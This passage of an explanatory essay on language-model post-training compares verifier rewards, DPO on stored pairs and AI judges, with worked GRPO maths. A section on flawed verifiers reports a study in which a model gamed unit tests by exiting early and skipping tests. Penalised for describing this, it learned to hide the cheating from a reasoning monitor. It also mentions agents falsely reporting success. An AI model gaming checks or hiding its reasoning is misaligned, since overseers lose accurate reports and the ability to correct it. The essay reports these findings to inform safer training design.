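# Choosing a training signal for a language model: verifiers, fixed preference pairs and AI judges

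## The three training signals and how they differ

Post-training turns a language model from a predictor of text into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. Developers usually begin by collecting good answers and training the model to imitate them. To go further, they need a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. A program can check the answer, for instance against a known result. People can compare pairs of answers ahead of time, and the developer can train on their stored choices. Or a second language model can judge answers that the first has just produced. Practitioners often call training against a checking program GRPO, training on stored pairs DPO, and training on an AI judge's verdicts RLAIF. Each name covers more than the signal, so comparisons between them are easy to misread.

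### From predicting text to answering

A model that has only been pretrained has learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a series of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

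The text that a user supplies is the prompt. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is therefore a product with one factor for each of its $T$ tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

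Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the policy, and one complete answer drawn from it is a rollout. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. All the methods below work by shifting probability from some answers to others.

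In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. Training raises the probability of each token in an answer, given the tokens before it. SFT is stable and takes little compute. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on small budgets, reports one SFT run in which the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps.

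### Why imitation may fall short

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) gave three arguments against relying on imitation. The SFT objective doesn't distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also rewards the model for copying every demonstration, including weak ones. And in use, the model has to continue from its own text, so a small error can lead to text unlike any in the training examples.

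Their experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. The result matters because the smaller model's summaries beat the texts that the larger model had learned to imitate. Some of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap.

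Verma gives a more everyday example. A model had learned to use a search engine from thousands of expert traces, including many in which the expert searched a second time. On a real question, it searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned the form of the traces but not how to decide when to search again. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also warns about superficial imitation, and adds that the problem can be worse for small models when the expert's format is hard for them to reproduce.

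Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, challenge the claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They tested models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and General Points, a card game about combining four numbers to reach 24. The SFT models' performance collapsed when the instructions changed. In Sokoban, though, the models were still solving the puzzle but kept writing "up" and "left" after the prompt had asked for numbered moves. When the researchers scored those moves by the old rules, success returned to near its usual level. Renaming the moves at random during training fixed this problem. Adding worked reasoning to the training examples helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning on both tasks.

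To get the worked reasoning, though, Lin and colleagues first trained another model on each task with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 answers per question from it and threw away the wrong ones. So imitation was enough given good, varied demonstrations, but in this case producing them took a reward and a correctness check. A developer without such demonstrations still needs a signal, either to find good answers or to improve on the ones they already have.

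### Reward

A reward is a number assigned to an answer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average reward of its own answers. *Lecture 3* of Lambert's course on post-training breaks the basic update into two factors. The first is the direction to move the parameters to make a given token more likely. The second is a number for how good the outcome was, often measured against an average. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

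This only works if the attempts differ in quality. Before any SFT, Verma's search model wrote malformed queries and every rollout failed the format check, so all of them got the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to get some attempts past the check, and training on the reward could start. This is the practical reason SFT normally comes first.

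### One request, three signals

Suppose the prompt is "Maya has 3 bags with 4 apples in each. She gives away 5 apples. How many are left? Explain it to an eight-year-old."

A verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is right, can pick out the final number and compare it with 7. Charm and padding don't affect the result, but the explanation doesn't either. An answer that sets up an equation in $x$ scores the same as one that has the child count out twelve apples and take five away. An answer that adds 3 and 4 and ignores the rest of the problem also gets full marks, because it arrives at 7. Verma, who favours verifiers, concedes that if the program checks a proxy for the goal, training will improve the proxy.

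Labelled pairs can capture what the program misses. Suppose a schoolbook publisher has kept pairs of explanations from past years, each marked with the one readers chose. Those choices may reflect a preference for short sentences and countable objects that nobody wrote down as a rule. The choices are noisy because people disagree. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on the better summary only about 73% of the time. The pairs also cover only the explanations those readers saw. If the model starts burying the sum in a long story about Maya's afternoon, and no stored pair contains anything like that, the data offer little guidance.

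An AI judge is another language model, which the developer prompts to compare two answers that the model in training has just written. It can compare long stories, or pick the explanation that an eight-year-old would follow more easily. Because the answers are new, the judgment reflects how the model writes now, and no person has to read them. But the judgment still comes from a model, which can choose an answer for its length or flattering tone.

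### What the names bundle together

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) are update rules, which turn a training signal into changes in the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a source of signal and does not specify an update rule. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. DPO uses a chosen and a rejected answer, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes it as treating alignment as a classification problem, with no separate reward model.

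Each name covers three separate choices: where the signal comes from, which update rule uses it, and whether the answers are sampled fresh during training. If someone reports that GRPO beat DPO, any of the three could be the cause.

The paper that introduced GRPO already pulled these apart. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the update for SFT, DPO, GRPO and several other methods in one form:

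$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the answer, $o_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the answers. The gradient coefficient, $GC$, is the weight the algorithm gives each token, using the reward. The weight is always 1 for SFT and depends on the signal for the other methods. In GRPO it can be negative, which lowers the answer's probability.

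Their experiments paired signals with training methods in a way that now looks reversed. DPO used pairs of answers sorted by a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct. GRPO used scores from a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers numerically.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO and DPO on both mathematics and everyday chat requests, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. For mathematics, a program marked the answers right or wrong. GRPO used these marks as rewards, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat requests, a reward model scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly as rewards, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. When the program marked every sampled answer to a problem right, or every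 one wrong, DPO had no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages were all zero.

| Source of the signal | Update rule | When the answers are sampled | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | GRPO | Fresh | The usual sense of "GRPO with a verifier" |
| People's choices | DPO | Before training | The usual sense of "DPO" |
| AI judge ranking two answers | DPO | Fresh | One form of RLAIF |
| AI judge giving scores | GRPO | Fresh | RLAIF by signal, GRPO by update rule |
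| Verifier | DPO | Before training | *DeepSeekMath*; Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Verifier | DPO | Fresh, or refreshed at intervals | Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Reward model | GRPO | Fresh | *DeepSeekMath*; Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Reward model | DPO | Before training, fresh, or refreshed at intervals | Lanchantin and colleagues |

### When the answers are sampled

On-policy training uses answers sampled from the current policy. Offline training uses answers collected before training began, which may come from people, another model, or the starting version of the policy. Answers from the starting version match the policy at the first step but become less representative of its output as it changes.

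Lanchantin and colleagues treated the difference between online and offline training as a matter of degree. A copy of the model generates the answers and receives the model's latest parameters after every $s$ updates. Training is online when $s = 1$, because the answers always come from the latest model, and offline when $s = \infty$, because the copy never changes. Values in between, such as 5, 10 or 100, give what they call semi-online training, which has the practical advantage that the copy can generate many answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

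Terminology varies in the wider literature. Zhao and colleagues note that "offline" and "online" traditionally describe whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing, while "off-policy" and "on-policy" describe whether the answers came from another source or from the model being trained. A dataset that gains new human-written explanations every day would be online in the traditional sense but still off-policy.

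Stored answers can contain behaviour that the model would hardly ever produce unaided, such as a clever way of drawing the apples. Fresh answers contain the model's actual mistakes, which stored answers may miss. Some of these mistakes appear only after the model has gone slightly wrong in an earlier sentence. Fresh answers also take more compute, because the model must write each one in full before it can be graded.

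The human judgments behind a training signal can be older than the answers it scores. In the summarisation work, people compared batches of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. The policy then trained on the reward model's scores for new summaries that no person had read.

### The reference model

Many of these methods keep a second copy of the policy, the reference model, usually frozen as it stood after SFT. Training measures how far the policy has moved from this copy and holds it back. Stiennon and colleagues did so by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

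$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy has become twice as likely as the SFT model to give a certain answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to discourage the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and to keep its answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are more reliable.

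The original form of GRPO puts a similar penalty directly into the training objective, and DPO builds the comparison with the reference model into its loss. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some DPO runs and updated it along with the generating copy in others. Lambert observes that developers often weaken or drop the penalty when a verifier supplies the reward, reasoning that a correctness check leaves less to exploit than a learned score. He also warns against confusing the reference model with the "old policy" in GRPO's formulas, which is the version of the policy that wrote the latest batch of answers.

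### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model and an AI judge are both usually language models, and both can rank two explanations of Maya's apples. They get their standards in different ways. To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and added an output layer that produces a single number. They then trained it on people's comparisons with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

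where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The standard lives in the parameters and comes from the data, in their case a set of about 65,000 comparisons. The data need not record taste at all: in *DeepSeekMath* the reward model learned from a rule's verdicts on whether answers were correct.

An AI judge scores responses or chooses between them using criteria the developer writes in a prompt, and it needs no training on comparisons for the task. If the publisher decides that explanations should suit five-year-olds, the developer can edit one sentence of the prompt. A reward model would normally need new comparisons and another round of training to reflect that decision.

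A single experiment can use both a reward model and AI judges for different purposes. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B supplied the training signal, and prompted GPT-4 models judged the finished policies on benchmarks. The judges played no part in training, so those runs are evidence about training on a reward model's scores.

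## Training against a program that checks the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades each of the policy's answers, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. Developers usually use GRPO or a method derived from it. Because of how the update is calculated, RLVR works only if the policy already succeeds some of the time and the program's verdicts are reliable.

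### One GRPO update, step by step

For the question about Maya's apples, the policy writes eight answers, and two of them end in 7. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the group's average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

The original version, from *DeepSeekMath*, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ:

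$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. If rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ answers are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In the apples example, it is about 0.43, and the advantages are roughly +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for incorrect ones.

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a correct answer includes irrelevant steps before it reaches 7, the update makes those steps more likely too. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but this requires a trained scoring model.

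The group average replaces the second network that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict the reward the policy will earn. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so GRPO saves memory by not using one. But GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the paper edition of Lambert's textbook. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 per question.

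The next step limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. A token in a wrong answer earns none once it has become 20% less likely. On the first update after sampling, $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 and the clipping does nothing. It matters when developers reuse a batch for several updates.

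GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. Finally, it subtracts the penalty for drifting from the reference model, called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Why later versions changed the formula

Suppose one wrong answer about the apples is 100 tokens long and another is 1,000. Both have an advantage of −0.25 before the division by the standard deviation. GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer, so each token's share is −0.0025 in the short answer and −0.00025 in the long one. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty on each token of a wrong answer by making the answer longer.

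*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and proposed a revision, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. In runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, the original formula kept lengthening answers even as reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. Some of the growth that researchers had often read as a sign of deeper reasoning therefore came from dividing by length. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO had the same bias, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it.

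Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that dividing gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026) quantify this effect in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For rewards of 0 and 1, the update points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and its size is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ under GRPO and to $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO.

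| Correct answers out of 8 | Multiplier under GRPO ($\sigma$) | Multiplier under Dr. GRPO ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both rules give the most weight to evenly split groups. The division narrows the gap, so a group with one success gets two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with less than half under Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the update follows average accuracy, but a developer may want to keep it because it gives hard questions more weight.

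*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gave the hardest questions the most weight. On number puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter base model went from 2.5% accuracy to about 80% with this weighting and 74% with GRPO. The weighting made no noticeable difference for models that began at 30% or 40% after supervised fine-tuning.

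Neither formula removes a distortion caused by the small group size. Suppose the policy solves a question 5% of the time. A correct answer then scores 0.95 above the policy's true average. But any group of eight that contains a correct answer averages at least 0.125, so the answer's advantage is at most 0.875. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO undervalues correct answers to hard questions in this way, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error without removing it.

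Many recipes have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because developers trust a correctness check more than a learned score, though that trust is misplaced if the verifier has a loophole. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that dropping the penalty frees the memory the reference model would occupy. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty because learning to reason at length moves the policy far from its starting point anyway.

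*DAPO* also changed the clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. For a token with probability 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so the limit has no effect. Unlikely tokens therefore gain probability slowly, and the answers in a group become more alike. Raising the upper $\varepsilon$ to 0.28 kept the answers more varied.

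ByteDance's team added its changes one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Better handling of answers that ran over the length limit and the looser clipping raised the score to 41%, and weighting all tokens equally raised it to 42%. Discarding groups in which every answer scored the same raised it to 50%. That last change gave the largest gain of any single change, though each gain depends on the changes added before it.

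Developers use different versions of GRPO, so the name alone doesn't specify which version a team used. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty but keeps both divisions. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) keeps a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01.

### What a verifier can check

For mathematics, the difficulty is recognising equivalent forms of the right answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *DAPO* avoids most of this by rewriting problems so that every answer is a whole number. If the original answer was $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new problem asks for $a+b+c$. A language model rewrote the problems beforehand, so the program marks answers without relying on a model's judgement.

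For code, the verifier runs tests. It checks only the behaviour that the tests exercise, so a program that passes may still be wrong elsewhere.

Format constraints are often the easiest to check. A few lines of code can count words, parse a data file or confirm that the reasoning and the answer appear in the right places. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* gives 0.9 of its reward for the answer and 0.1 for the format. Heckel and colleagues found such a format bonus unnecessary on their number puzzles. Format rewards can be worthwhile when the constraint is part of the task. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, extended reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell by five points.

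An agent that uses a computer needs a verifier that inspects what it left behind, such as a saved file or a new database entry, because the agent may report success even when its edit wasn't saved. Writing a separate check for every task takes work, so developers have tried having language models write the checks as scripts. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such scripts with the official checks of three benchmarks. The scripts accepted 17% of failed runs on phone tasks, 26% on desktop tasks and 22% on scientific software.

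Sun and colleagues' own system uses a model to look for evidence in the files and on the screen. It lowered the error to 8% on the phone tasks and 14% on the desktop tasks. But it gave no verdict on about a fifth of those runs, which the comparison counted as rejections. It is also no longer a hard verifier, because a model chooses and interprets the checks.

### The policy has to succeed some of the time

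GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. When the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The share of groups from which GRPO can learn is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 answers per group | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
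| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | almost 100% |

At a pass rate of 1%, more than nine in ten groups of eight are wasted. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would teach the policy nothing. Mixed groups are also less informative on hard questions. Getting 95% of the update that a very large group would give takes 11 answers at a pass rate of 50% and 69 at 5%.

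A developer can measure a model's pass rate on each question before training and keep the questions with intermediate rates. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* estimates these rates without known answers. It samples nine answers per question, treats the most common one as provisionally correct, and keeps the question if three to seven of the nine match it. Agreement is an imperfect proxy for correctness because a model can repeat the same mistake.

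*DAPO* keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, cite evidence that such resampling can triple the computation on average. ByteDance's team argues that a few very long answers often account for most of the waiting time anyway, and its run reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. Whether resampling saves time overall probably depends on how the training system schedules its work.

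Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to give the model a signal to learn from. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter base model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found that the prompt determined whether there was any signal. The standard run showed the model three worked examples before each question. If the model still never succeeds, it needs demonstrations. Yan and colleagues provided these by mixing 128 worked solutions into training.

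Heckel and colleagues' weighting gives every answer in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, so the policy can still learn something from that group. It learns to avoid those answers, but the penalty can't direct it towards a correct answer it hasn't sampled.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek used these rewards to train a model without any SFT, applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The rewards covered only the answer's accuracy and format, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

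The model's answers grew longer during training, and DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model began to reconsider what it had written. The model also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that people found hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company ran a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before this training.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that sampled answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base contained "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, which makes R1-Zero's "aha moment" look less dramatic. Training made these words more frequent in R1-Zero, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. It is harder to establish whether training also produced an ability that the base model lacked.

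### Does RLVR add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to their base models. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts, often hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

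This is plausible because GRPO can reward only answers that the policy has sampled, so it works by raising the probability of successes that already occur. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports other results consistent with this explanation. Reinforcement learning barely improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until the researchers pretrained it further on mathematics. A Qwen model with a suitable prompt format nearly doubled its accuracy on hard problems after training only on easy ones, which suggests that it was using knowledge it already had.

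Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Given hundreds of attempts, a base model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, just as a child can add 3 and 4 and get Maya's 7. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept an advantage over the base models even at large $k$.

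Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia question the length of the training runs instead. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, keeping a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model had failed on every attempt.

Even so, no number of failures proves that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. So part of the dispute is over whether raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in two counts as a new ability. It does for practical purposes if someone wants the answer on the first attempt, but not if they hope training will discover methods the base model would never produce.

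Most work from 2026 repeats the cautious view but doesn't settle the question. Yan and colleagues write that models trained this way still struggle to explore beyond their base models. Verma titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Sharpening can still produce large gains. In Heckel and colleagues' experiment, a model that already solved an occasional puzzle improved from 2.5% to 80%. On balance, the evidence supports RLVR as a way to make rare successes common. The evidence that it creates wholly new abilities comes from fewer and much longer runs.

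### What a flawed verifier does to training

Suppose a policy solves a task 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are correct, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 18 of the 67 rewarded answers, or 27%, are correct. If the policy solved the task 50% of the time, about 95% of the answers rewarded by the same verifier would be correct.

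The scientific tasks in *VeriCUA* show this effect. The scripts accepted 22% of failed runs and 73% of successful ones. Since the agent succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, barely half of the runs that passed were real successes.

A flawed verifier can also hide a shortage of signal. At a true pass rate of 2%, about 15% of groups of eight contain both correct and wrong answers, but with the error rates above, 43% would receive mixed rewards. A developer watching that figure would think the task was suitably difficult, when most of those groups were mixed only because of the verifier's mistakes.

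The damage from these errors depends on whether they follow a pattern. If they are random, a correct answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favors correct answers, but with a weaker and noisier signal. If the verifier always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, that kind earns 1.00 every time, more than a correct answer does on average, and it may be much easier to write. GRPO will then make it more common, and an average error rate measured before training won't reveal this problem.

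Test suites written by professionals contain errors of both kinds. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model's fix has to pass the project's tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because they looked suspicious, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of it. SWE-bench Verified measures finished models and is not a training reward, but a developer who builds training tasks from software projects and their existing tests should expect similar faults.

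### When the policy games the tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that exploited flaws in the checking program during training. The model had to write code that passed unit tests. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, which the system counted as a success, and to raise a signal that made the testing software skip a test. Both tricks spread across most of the training tasks, and the team had to repair the environment.

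In a case like this, the reward keeps rising while the policy gets no better at the task. Researchers can detect the problem by running a second set of tests that isn't used in training, or by having a person read a sample of the highest-scoring answers. In the OpenAI study, a second model monitored the policy's written reasoning and caught many of the tricks, because the reasoning often described them explicitly. When the researchers penalized such descriptions, the policy learned to cheat without mentioning it.

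### Why random rewards improved some models

A model can improve even when its rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

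Random advantages cancel out on average, and Shao and colleagues traced the improvement to clipping instead. As the numbers from *DAPO* show, the upper limit restricts probability increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. Training on random advantages therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write Python code to solve problems, and its answers were more accurate when it did. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training.

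*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains.

Together these findings explain why the effect appeared in one family of models and on familiar problems. They also weaken the evidence from the many studies that tested a training method only on Qwen models and well-known mathematics benchmarks. A run with random rewards is an easy control. If it does nearly as well as a run with the real verifier, the verifier isn't responsible for most of the gain.

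### Auditing a verifier while the policy changes

A developer who measured the verifier's errors before training may want to measure them again as the policy improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that one natural way of doing this gives misleading results.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if it has the right format and the right number, and a separate verifier scores the format. An audit takes fresh answers from the policy and measures how often a successful answer gets a higher format score than a failed one, where guessing would give 0.5. Early in training, many answers fail because of their format, and the verifier separates them easily from successes. Later, the policy reliably produces the right format, so nearly all the remaining failures are due to a wrong number. The verifier can't distinguish these from successes because it is designed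 to check only the format.

In the GSM8K experiment, the share of answers in the right format rose from 42% to 98%, and the audit score fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The verifier was still almost perfect at spotting answers in the wrong format. Even a verifier that checked format perfectly would have scored badly, because its audit score would be $1 - q/2$, where $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format. At $q = 0.96$, that is 0.52.

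Retraining a verifier in response to the low score can make it worse. In another experiment, a language model proposed ways to process heart signals on a small device, and a learned verifier checked whether each proposal fitted the device's memory and speed limits. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the verifier on the improved policy's proposals, with overall success as the label. Its ability to separate proposals that fitted from those that didn't fell from perfect to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision trees. Using labels for the device limits didn't always prevent this, because the improved policy no longer produced enough violations to learn from. Adding stored proposals from the earlier policy did prevent it.

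These verifiers were small, and nobody trained a policy with reinforcement learning against the retrained versions, so how much this would harm a large language model is unknown. The problem also disappears if the developer has trusted labels for each check and audits it on its own failures. A hard verifier isn't retrained, so it can't forget anything, but its error rate can still change as the policy writes different answers. A developer therefore needs old failures, to confirm that the program still catches them, and fresh accepted answers, to find loopholes that didn't show up before training.

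## Training on a fixed set of labelled pairs

Nobody can write a program to check much of what people want from a language model. A developer may still have a record of past choices between answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on that record. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published the method in May 2023. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that have since used DPO or a variant.

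### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO begins with the goal behind Stiennon and colleagues' penalised reward, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\pi(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the log-ratio, which is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to give the answer.

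Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise, and the two terms then fit inside one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them so:

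$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% when $\beta = 1$ and 88% when $\beta = 0.5$, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model for the same reward.

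Real prompts have far too many possible answers for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

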